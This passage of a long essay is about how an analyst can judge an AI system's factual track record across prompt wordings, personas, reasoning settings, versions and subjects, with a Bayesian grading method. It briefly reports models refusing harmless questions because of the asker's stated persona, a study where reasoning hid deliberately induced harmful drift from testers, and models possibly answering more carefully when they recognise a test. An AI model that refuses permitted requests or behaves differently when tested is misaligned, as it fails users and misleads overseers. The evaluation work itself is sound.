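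GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer ones have the same weakness to some degree. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but cause other models to make mistakes. They tested GPT-5 on rewordings of factual questions it had first answered correctly. On one set, a single rewording produced an error 9.9 percent of the time, and at least one of five rewordings did so for 26.0 percent of questions. On two other sets, the figure for five rewordings was between 12 and 18 percent. Ordinary users should see fewer errors, because these rewordings were chosen to cause mistakes and an AI judge decided whether they kept the original meaning.

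If every question had the same 9.9 percent risk of error each time, five rewordings would have produced at least one error on about 41 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 26 percent, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in a smaller group of fragile questions. A grader can look for what those questions have in common.

Rewording a prompt generally seems to make a track record less reliable than before, but by less than a new version does. In Guo's study of paper reviews, prompt changes shifted the verdicts less than version changes did.

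### How a human witness compares

People are sensitive to wording too. If a lawyer asks a dock worker "The ship was flying a Greek flag, wasn't it?", he may say yes even if he never noticed the flag, so a careful interviewer asks what flag it was flying. But few witnesses would give different answers to "Who owns this ship?" and "Which company does this ship belong to?", and most of the rewordings in these studies don't suggest an answer either.

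A witness also remembers his first answer and usually wants to be consistent, so hearing it again adds little evidence. A model in a new conversation has no record of the earlier one, unless the product has a memory feature. The analyst can therefore word a question about a ship several ways, ask each version in a separate conversation, and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning.

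Agreement across different wordings of a question is weaker evidence than it seems that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1 gave no correct answer to half of the SimpleQA questions in any wording. A model that learned the wrong owner from an outdated register may name that owner however the analyst words the question.

Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question before answering it, and report that six of seven models improved, measured by the number of right answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined far less often. The share of its answers that were right fell from 19 to 15 percent, so it became a less reliable source. GPT-4.1 improved slightly, with 2.4 percentage points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones.

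### Who is asking

People often introduce themselves before asking a question. Developers train models to adapt their replies to the user, so an introduction can affect the tone of a reply. It can also affect whether the model answers and what it says, though the correct answer to a factual question, such as who owns a ship, doesn't depend on who asks.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, with a short description of the asker before each question. Some of these personas fitted the question, and others were picked at random from a public collection. For a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the fitting persona was a trainee researching the history of his field, and the random one was an aspiring shipbroker. Random personas clearly lowered the accuracy of all six models on only one set, PubMedQA,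 which consists of biomedical questions answered with yes, no or maybe.

| Model | No persona | Fitting persona | Random persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

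With a random persona, Claude Sonnet 3 lost 55 percent of its original accuracy, and the other five models lost between 7 and 20 percent. On TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions, Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 87.6 to 60.0 percent, and none of the others lost more than 1.3 points.

The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which a random persona had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know, and in 206 it refused because the question was unrelated to the asker. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, one model replied that it could not help with illegal activities. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from missing answers, which delay the analyst, whereas a false name could let the wrong ship sail.

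Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5 percent on SimpleQA without a persona and 31.4 percent with a random one. Its score fell to 14.5 percent when the asker was someone who believes what they read, and to 16.0 percent when the asker was a sceptic who demands proof. A test that used only random personas would not have shown these drops.

All these results come from tests with a system prompt that told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. A random persona changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22 percent of its original value without that prompt, and by 0.3 percent with it. Two offices that use the same snapshot can therefore differ in how much an officer's introduction affects the model's accuracy, depending on a system prompt that the officers may never see.

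All six models are old, and a user can't assume that their successors will show the same losses, just as a user couldn't assume that a good record would carry over. But an analyst can easily repeat the test by asking 50 old questions twice, first with "I am a customs officer" in front of each and then with "I am a student", to see whether the answers change.

### What character the model has

An operator can also give the model itself a persona, usually through the system prompt. The Grok incidents, which were caused by altered prompts, show how much a few lines can change a model's behavior. A developer can instill a persona more deeply by training the model on examples of the desired manner.

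Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied the effect of a warm manner in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The warmer models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for making replies warmer were to keep all factual details the same, add little and use no emojis. The warmth was to come from empathy, reassurance, acknowledgement of the user's feelings and the tone of a close friend.

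My guess is that the reassurance causes the trouble. The easiest way to reassure someone is often to agree with them, so a model that learns to reassure people may also learn to agree with them. Someone who writes "I'm worried I've held this ship for nothing. It is Greek-owned, isn't it?" is asking for comfort as well as a fact.

An operator who makes an assistant friendlier probably won't think of this as a change to its accuracy and may not tell anyone, but it gives an analyst reason to test the assistant again. A system prompt that asks for warmth doesn't change the model's weights, so it may affect accuracy differently than training for warmth does, and a track record under one is poor evidence about the other.

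### How much the model reasons first

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators often shorten this step or switch it off to save time and money. The model computes its answer from all the text so far, including its own reasoning, so shortening or removing that reasoning changes the input.

Faghih and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models both ways. The table shows SimpleQA results for two of them, though the questions with usable results differed slightly from row to row.

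| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Off | 1.1% | 36.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | On | 1.1% | 77.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 4.2% | 67.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 3.8% | 50.1% | 46.1% |

With reasoning on, the small model gave more than twice as many wrong answers, while the large one gave about a quarter fewer. A record of right answers alone would show almost no difference for either model. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised the share of questions the large model answered correctly from 65.2 to 81.8 percent in the original wording and from 44.1 to 69.8 percent in every wording. The effect depends on both the model and the questions, so there is no standard correction to apply when an operator changes this setting.

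A reasoning setting can also hide the effect of a change in the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave copies of two small open-weight models extra training on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all across the copies. He was studying disposition, meaning tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, and most of his results don't measure factual accuracy.

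One of Kaplan's tests measured self-interest with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would turn down resources or influence its task didn't require. Another model scored the replies. In his null comparison, two sets of answers from the same copy typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

He also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 for the 80 percent detection rate. For one comparison, it came to 3.2 points. Detecting a change half that size would take about 120 questions instead of 30, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A better scorer would have helped very little, because most of the noise came from the models' randomness.

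Of the two models, only Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering. The table shows how far its self-interest score fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice, and how often it gave harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
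| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75 percent, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing wrong with the self-interest score. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower and gave harmful answers to 42 percent of the medical questions instead of 2 percent. The medical answers are the closest the study comes to measuring accuracy. The true rates of harmful answers are probably higher, because the scorer recognised only 77 percent of answers already known to be harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning step, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

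A few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens) hid most of the change, shrinking the fall at 75 percent from 21 points to 5. A row of dots in place of the reasoning also seemed to reduce the fall somewhat, although that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the extra training mainly changed the direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning. He also suggests that reasoning may bring back more of what the model learned in its original safety training. He has not tested the first idea directly, which would mean repeating the training with reasoning included.

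This study shows that a change in the weights can have almost no visible effect at one setting and a large effect at another. If the analyst tests with high reasoning and the other port uses none, her next test could find no problem even though that port's answers had become much worse. However, this is one researcher's study of two small models that he damaged on purpose, and it doesn't show that a provider's ordinary update would behave the same way.

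### Recording the spread

The analyst should record the spread of results over several phrasings instead of one figure. She might take 100 ships whose owners she has checked and ask about each in five wordings that officers use, starting a new conversation for every question. In an invented example, the five wordings score 93, 92, 91, 90 and 84 percent. The average is 90 percent, but the system is right in all five wordings for only 78 of the ships.

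An office that always sends the same template should use the figure for that template. If officers write their own prompts each time, the average is the better guide, and the 84 percent shows that one wording needs attention. The wording made no difference for 78 of the ships in this test.

She should also ask one of the wordings five times. If the system is right all five times for 86 ships, then chance explains perhaps four ships of the drop from 90 to 78, and the wording explains the other eight. The 500 answers in the main test cover only 100 ships, and answers about the same ship tend to be right or wrong together. In Kaplan's data, this made the variance of some comparisons up to three times larger than with independent answers. At three times the variance, 500 answers give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

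Averaging over wordings makes sense because they will keep varying from one question to the next. The reasoning setting and system prompt usually stay fixed within an office, so an average over them would not describe any particular office, and each combination in use needs its own entry in the record. The other port can reuse the analyst's 100 ships and their checked owners, but it has to collect the answers with its own prompt and setting.

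## Carrying a record from one subject to another

The customs analyst's system has been right for 92 percent of the shipowners she checked. Now a colleague wants to ask it which sanctions apply to a cargo, using the same snapshot, prompt and reasoning setting, so only the subject is new. Two research findings seem to conflict here. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so her record should be some evidence of the system's accuracy on sanctions law. But a model can be much more accurate on some subjects than on others, so the record may be very weak evidence.

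### One ability behind many scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects AI test results, compared the order in which different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation for all pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 again means the same order. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (One passage on Epoch's page gives these last two figures the other way round.)

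Psychologists have found that people's abilities are correlated. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to how many abilities someone has.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common ability. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models. A single sum captured about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar. A second sum was barely significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models scored high on the second sum if they were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

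Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, which raises the correlation between tests that cover both. Epoch AI warns that tests covering only recent models may disagree more. Some of its correlations are also based on as few as five models. The colleague has to choose between recent models, so the correlation that applies to her may be lower than 0.68.

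Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study from 2023 that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found one. Even a single dominant factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, all the scores depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them at once. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, a model could be excellent on ships and poor on sanctions because nobody had worked on sanctions.

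### Why a shared ranking does not give an error rate

Suppose that the deep world is the real one. Each model m has a single ability a, each subject s has a single difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_m − d_s))).

Give model A an ability of 3.5 and model B an ability of 3.0. Let the difficulty be 0 for ship owners, 1 for port rules and 2.15 for sanctions law. The formula then gives these error rates:

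| | Ship owners | Port rules | Sanctions law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 30% |

Model A is better in every subject, so the three rankings agree perfectly. But someone who assumed its 3 percent error rate on ships also applied to sanctions law would expect three wrong answers in 100 and get about 21. Choosing the better model avoids between two and nine errors per 100 questions, while moving from ships to sanctions law adds 18 for model A. A correlation across models doesn't show this increase because it only compares the models with one another, and their order would stay the same if sanctions law became harder for all of them.

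The common ability is still useful if someone has already tested another model on the new subject. In this example, model A's odds of being right are 1.65 times model B's in every subject. If model B gets 70 of 100 sanctions questions right, its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.65 gives model A odds of 3.85, or an error rate of about 21 percent. The colleague would therefore learn more about model A from model B's adjusted record on sanctions than from model A's own record on ships. Model B might well be the previous version of the same system. The method fails if the ratio of the odds changes from subject to subject, as it does with real models.

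### Predicting from what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the question itself. They wrote 18 scales, including logical reasoning, five branches of knowledge and how unusual a question is. A language model followed written instructions to rate each question on each scale, from 0 to "5 or more". The researchers used this method to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and put the questions to 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate.

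A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale and its strength on the third doesn't make up for that.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They tested the program on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in 84 percent of pairs when it had been trained on other questions from the same tasks, 81 percent when the tasks were new, and 75 percent when the whole benchmark was new. Its predicted chances differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one, two and four percentage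 points, respectively.

A model's overall accuracy can't show which of two questions is harder for it. The o1 model answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, but that average gives the same prediction for an easy question and a hard one, so using it to guess which is which is no better than tossing a coin.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The study's method depends on treating abilities separately, though its title might suggest support for a single general ability. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, whereas its quantitative and logical reasoning improved when it wrote out its reasoning first. Predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for the reasoning models, the ones in the study most like current systems.

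The colleague therefore can't rely on the subject's name to judge how far the record carries over. Asking whether a company appears on a published sanctions list is much like asking who owns a ship, but working out whether a part-owned subsidiary may insure a cargo under two countries' rules takes several steps of reasoning. Her neighbour's 400 checks include nothing like that second question.

### Accuracy from subject to subject

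The broadest test of facts by subject is *AA-Omniscience*, from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 hard questions to 36 models without web search. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. The prompt told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

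net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Refusals and partly correct answers count as zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best total, with 4.8, and led in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. The models' ranking therefore changes with the subject, which can't happen in the invented example with one ability.

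A high general capability score did not guarantee a high net score either. Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's index of overall intelligence but gave too many wrong answers here. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the leaders on most tests, did better than several models with broader abilities.

The published results by subject are in a coloured chart, in which Jackson and colleagues scaled each subject separately, from its worst model to its best. The chart shows which models lead in law, but not how much more often one model errs in law than in health, which is what the colleague needs to know. AIgazine, a news site, reports some unscaled scores for programming languages. It lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56 for JavaScript questions and 34 for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 50 for JavaScript and 56 for Python. If the site copied these figures correctly, Python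 can't simply be the harder subject, because Claude did better on it.

A model's total score also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. Of the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of the answers are dates, so a model that is weak on dates would get a low mark for factual accuracy in general. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions with a more even spread of topics and types of answer, but it reports only one total per model, so a reader still can't look up a model's accuracy on geography. A customs office that wanted to estimate its own error rate would have to reweight the results by topic to match its own mix of questions.

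### The same model on different kinds of task

One question on a subject may require a model to recall a fact, while another on the same subject may require it to search for a fact, find it in a document or read it off a picture. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, measures each of these separately. The table shows the share of accurate responses for five of the 15 models tested.

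| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

These rates are low because Google picked hard questions. For the memory test, it kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The columns also differ in difficulty, so one model's scores in two columns are not directly comparable. But a difference in difficulty should affect every model in roughly the same way, and the gap between columns varies widely by model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points higher with search than from memory, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 15 models at answering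 from a supplied document and thirteenth at answering with search.

Google's own models did well on these tests, and Google used a Gemini model to propose the answers to the memory questions and to grade the responses. People checked the proposed answers, and a panel of models from three companies produced the same ranking as the Gemini grader, so bias towards Google's models probably doesn't explain the pattern.

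Whether a system searches may therefore affect its accuracy more than the subject of the question does. Haas and colleagues report that models allowed to use tools answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly. But that benchmark asks for single published facts, and the answers needed in much professional work are harder to look up.

### Search tools in legal work

An inference from one kind of task to another can go badly wrong, as legal research shows. Magesh and colleagues tested tools that search a legal database before answering, and found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds describes the test as registered in advance. The vendors had promised citations free of hallucination, which must have seemed reasonable because a search step helps a great deal on factual questions.

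A legal tool can find a real case and still describe it wrongly, or cite it for something it doesn't support. Testing whether the system can look up the year a town was founded would reveal neither mistake. The 17 percent figure is a result for particular products at a particular time, so neither it nor the vendors' promise measures how reliable today's legal tools are.

Newer tests of legal work are stricter about such errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also lists the company's version of a test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Three AI judges grade each finished document against the source documents and give it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A client would judge it in much the same way, since one invented clause can make an otherwise good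 memo useless.

### What a refusal means

If a system reliably declined questions it couldn't answer correctly, its uneven knowledge would be more a nuisance than a danger. The colleague would get fewer answers about sanctions, but she could trust the ones she got. Models differ widely in how often they decline. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found rates from 0.7 percent for GPT-4.1 and o3 to 66.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

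A model that declines enough questions can make true statements about as often as a model that knows more. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 55.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it attempted only about a third of them, and 54.1 percent of its attempts were right, almost the same as Gemini's 55.9 percent.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the top net score, 54, in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest share of right answers, 68 percent. Newer models score far higher than Claude Opus 4.1, which once led with 4.8, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the easiest questions.

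The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for an error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59 percent of all the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and gave no full answer to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent wrongly. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 93 percent of Carbon's answers were right, compared with about 76 percent of Fable's, so Fable was the less reliable source on this test even though it answered more questions correctly.

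However, how often a model declines to answer varies from task to task. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined in two of their tests, and how often it was right when it answered.

| Model | Declined, from memory | Right when it answered | Declined, with search | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 77.6% | 4.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.0% | 35.5% | 16.9% | 88.2% |
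| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 49.6% | 22.5% | 87.5% |

With search, about seven in eight answers from each of the three models were right. Without it, nearly two in three of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were wrong, yet it declined to answer slightly less often. Someone who had come to trust Claude's answers with search could not have told from its refusal rate that they had become less reliable. GPT-5 mini declined more often without search, but half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

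### What a confident answer means

A phrase such as "fairly confident" can also change its meaning between subjects, even if the model uses it in exactly the same way. Let r be the share of a model's answers in a subject that are right. Let u be the share of right answers that it marks "fairly confident", and w the share of wrong answers that it marks so. The chance that a marked answer is right is then

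P(right | marked) = r × u / (r × u + (1 − r) × w).

Suppose model A marks 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones with a certain phrase in every subject. On ship owners, where it is right 97 percent of the time, about 1 percent of the marked answers are wrong. On sanctions law, where it is right 79 percent of the time, about 8 percent are wrong. The phrase still separates better answers from worse ones, but more wrong answers carry it on sanctions law because the model makes more mistakes there.

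A model may also be worse at noticing its mistakes in an unfamiliar subject. If it marked 60 percent of its wrong answers about sanctions "fairly confident" instead of 30 percent, about 15 percent of the answers with that label would be wrong. An office that accepts "fairly confident" answers without a check therefore needs to measure how often they are wrong in each subject. The same applies when the model states its confidence as a percentage.

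### Whether people can foresee the weak subjects

People are also more reliable on some subjects than others. A court accepts an expert witness for a particular field, so a naval architect who explains why a hull cracked has no special standing on sanctions law. Even within her field, she may know a lot about tankers and little about ferries. But her strengths mostly follow her training and jobs, which a lawyer can read on her CV and ask her about. Other naval architects have similar gaps, so a court that has heard several has some idea of what to expect from the next.

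A model has no comparable CV. It may have seen some text on almost every subject, and knowing that a fact was in its training data doesn't show that the model can recall it. Every answer in the FACTS memory test is in Wikipedia, which Cheng and colleagues assume all large language models are trained on. The models tested still answered only 16 to 76 percent of the questions correctly.

Users may also expect abilities that go together in people to go together in a model. A person who can solve university-level mathematics problems can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve extremely hard problems of that kind and still get some basic sums wrong. A user who tested only the hard problems would be confident about the easy ones because of a pattern that holds for people but not for the model.

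The prediction program did much better than chance using scales that people can understand, so a model's errors are not arbitrary. But it had thousands of graded answers from the same model to learn from, and on a new benchmark it still put one pair in four in the wrong order. A user has far fewer examples, although she may know the subject better. The program's results don't show how well users would predict a model's errors, or whether they would find another person's mistakes easier to predict.

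The colleague can test how well she predicts the system's errors with little extra work. Before she checks 50 answers about sanctions, she marks the ten she trusts least. Suppose ten of the 50 turn out to be wrong. If she had marked answers at random, she would have caught about two of the wrong ones. If she caught seven, her sense of where the system is weak is good enough to help decide which answers to check first. If she caught only two, she should choose the answers to check at random.

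## Building a fresh record by testing and computing the grade

When the version, the prompt or the subject has changed, the customs analyst can build a new record by asking the system questions whose answers she already knows. A language model can answer thousands of questions in a day, whereas a human informant who reports twice a month would need about 18 years to reach 430 checked reports, even if the service checked every one.

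This speed is the best reason to think that an AI system can have a useful track record. An analyst can check 1,000 answers from a new version before using it for real work. She can test the subjects that matter to her instead of waiting for them to come up, and she can compare two versions by asking them the same questions. A handler couldn't test an informant this way, because the informant would notice being asked 400 questions with known answers.

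Some people would still trust only a record of real work. In a case about a dog, the US Supreme Court weighed tests against a field record.

### A drug dog's tests and its field record

The case was *Florida v. Harris* (2013), and the opinion is on FindLaw. In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and refused a search. Wheetley walked his German shepherd, Aldo, around the truck, and the dog signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs that Aldo could detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same door handle, and Wheetley searched the truck but found nothing of interest.

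Harris argued that both alerts were false and that Wheetley had no good reason to search. The Florida Supreme Court sided with Harris and held that the state must produce a dog's field record, including how often the dog signalled when there were no drugs. Wheetley had no such record, because he kept notes only on alerts that led to arrests.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can mislead in two ways. If a dog fails to signal at a car that contains drugs, the officer does not search it, so nobody learns of the miss. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be well hidden or may have been removed and left a smell. In a controlled test, the examiner knows where the drugs are. "The better measure of a dog's reliability thus comes away from the field," Kagan wrote.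 She also wondered how the Florida court would deal with "a rookie dog", which, like a new version of a model, has no field record.

The analyst's field record has the gap that Kagan described. If the system names a respectable owner for a ship that belongs to a sanctioned one, the ship sails and she may never learn of the mistake. If it names a suspicious owner, she holds the ship and investigates. She will therefore catch far more of the errors that wrongly implicate a ship than of those that wrongly clear one.

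But the ruling gives tests only limited support. The legal standard was a "fair probability" of finding evidence, which is lower than many uses of an AI system require. The Court also said a defendant may argue that a test was too easy or badly designed, that the officer cued the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Aldo had taken a 120-hour course and practised for four hours a week, and his training logs showed that he always found the drugs. But Wheetley had hidden them himself, so he could have unintentionally given away their location. Harris's lawyers didn't object to the lack of blind testing until the case reached the Supreme Court, which was too late for the Court to consider it. The privacy group EPIC had filed a brief asking for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of future investigative techniques.

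Kagan's objections apply to field records that leave out undetected errors. The analyst can avoid this fault by deciding in advance to have every tenth real answer fully investigated, whatever its content. Her record will then cover real questions and miss few errors. Where an office can do this, the record is better evidence than a laboratory test or a list of errors that happened to come to light.

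### Whether test results hold outside the test

A model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training. This matters less for a source of facts than for a student, because a model that has memorised a ship register is a good source on the ships in that register. The score is misleading when the model has seen the test questions more often than the questions people will actually ask, as can happen with a published test. The analyst can avoid this by writing her own questions about ships that appear in no public test and keeping the questions private. She can also replace some of them each time she tests, because a provider may train later models on what users send.

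Testers can also keep their questions from developers. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Its first three tasks all involve image analysis, so it does not yet help with grading factual answers.

Test questions can also differ from real ones. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that field reports increasingly show a gap between AI agents' test results and their performance in real use. Their study of 14 models, with more than 500 test runs, also suggested such a gap, though they called its findings preliminary. The study was about agents, which carry out tasks, so the gap for plain factual questions may be smaller or larger. The analyst's best remedy is to draw her test questions from requests her office has received, keeping the original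 wording and spelling mistakes.

A model may recognise a test and answer more carefully. It might reason for longer or admit doubt more often, though it still can't recall a shipowner it never learned about. The analyst can make the test harder to recognise by scattering its questions among the day's real requests, using the ordinary account and prompt. She can then compare the results with those of an open test. If the system does clearly better in the open test, she should base the grade on the hidden one.

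The hardest objection concerns questions whose answers nobody learns. An intelligence service may ask what a foreign minister intends and never find out. Suppose the analyst can eventually check 70 percent of her questions, and the system is right on 94 percent of those. Its accuracy on all her questions could be anywhere from 66 percent, if every answer she can't check is wrong, to 96 percent, if they are all right. More testing on the checkable questions will not narrow this range by much.

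She can narrow it only by arguing that the two groups of questions are alike. She might use questions that were unanswerable when the office asked them but that a later event or an opened archive has since settled. If the system did as well on those as on the rest, she has some reason to expect the same of questions that are still open. But the settled questions may be easier than the open ones, so some doubt remains. The same difficulty arises with human sources such as Garbo, whose German controllers never discovered that he was a double agent.

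### From counts to a grade

Suppose the analyst asked the old version about 160 more ships before the provider retired it. She now has 400 checked answers from that version alone, of which 380 were right. She asks the new version 60 questions, and it gets 51 right. The old rate is 95 percent and the new one is 85 percent, but 60 answers is a small sample. She needs a way to combine the two results.

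She can start from a prior, which is a statement of how likely each possible accuracy seemed before any answers came in. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, grade sources from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. A Beta distribution has two parameters, and its mean is the first divided by the sum of the two. Each right answer adds one to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds one to the second. After R right and W wrong answers, the estimate is therefore

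(1 + R) / (2 + R + W).

A source with no record gets a grade of 50 percent, and one whose only answer so far was right gets 67 percent. The prior soon has little effect on the grade as answers accumulate.

The carry-over weight comes from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, who wanted to use old clinical trials when analysing new ones. If a source's accuracy is θ, the probability of a particular run of R₀ right and W₀ wrong answers is θ^R₀ × (1 − θ)^W₀. Ibrahim and Chen raise this probability for the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. Raising it to the power 0.1 gives the same expression as a record one-tenth the size, so for right and wrong answers the method only requires multiplying the old counts by a:

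estimate = (1 + aR₀ + R) / (2 + a(R₀ + W₀) + R + W).

An old answer counts as much as a new one at a weight of 1 and not at all at a weight of 0. The table shows how three weights affect the analyst's record.

| Carry-over weight | Right answers counted | Wrong answers counted | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 + 51 = 431 | 20 + 9 = 29 | 93.5% | 91% to 96% |
| 0.1 | 38 + 51 = 89 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 88.2% | 82% to 94% |
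| 0 | 51 | 9 | 83.9% | 75% to 93% |

Each interval is approximate and extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, m. The standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m)/(s + 1), where s is the sum of the Beta distribution's parameters. In the middle row, m is 0.882 and s is 102, so the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points.

The highest estimate also has the narrowest interval, but that precision depends on assuming that nothing relevant changed between versions. The new answers are evidence against that assumption. If the new version were still right 95 percent of the time, a sample of 60 would contain nine or more errors only about three times in 1,000.

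Under the Admiralty Code, the analyst had to treat the new version as either the old source (a weight of 1) or a source she had never used (a weight of 0). A weight in between lets her count it as partly the same source, but she has to justify the number.

### Choosing the carry-over weight

The weight should depend on how much accuracy has changed at past updates. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, show how to calculate it. Let n₀ be the number of old answers, and let v be the variance of one answer, which is p(1 − p) for a source with accuracy p. Let D be the variance of the change in accuracy from one version to the next. In these terms, their result is

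a = 1 / (1 + n₀D/v).

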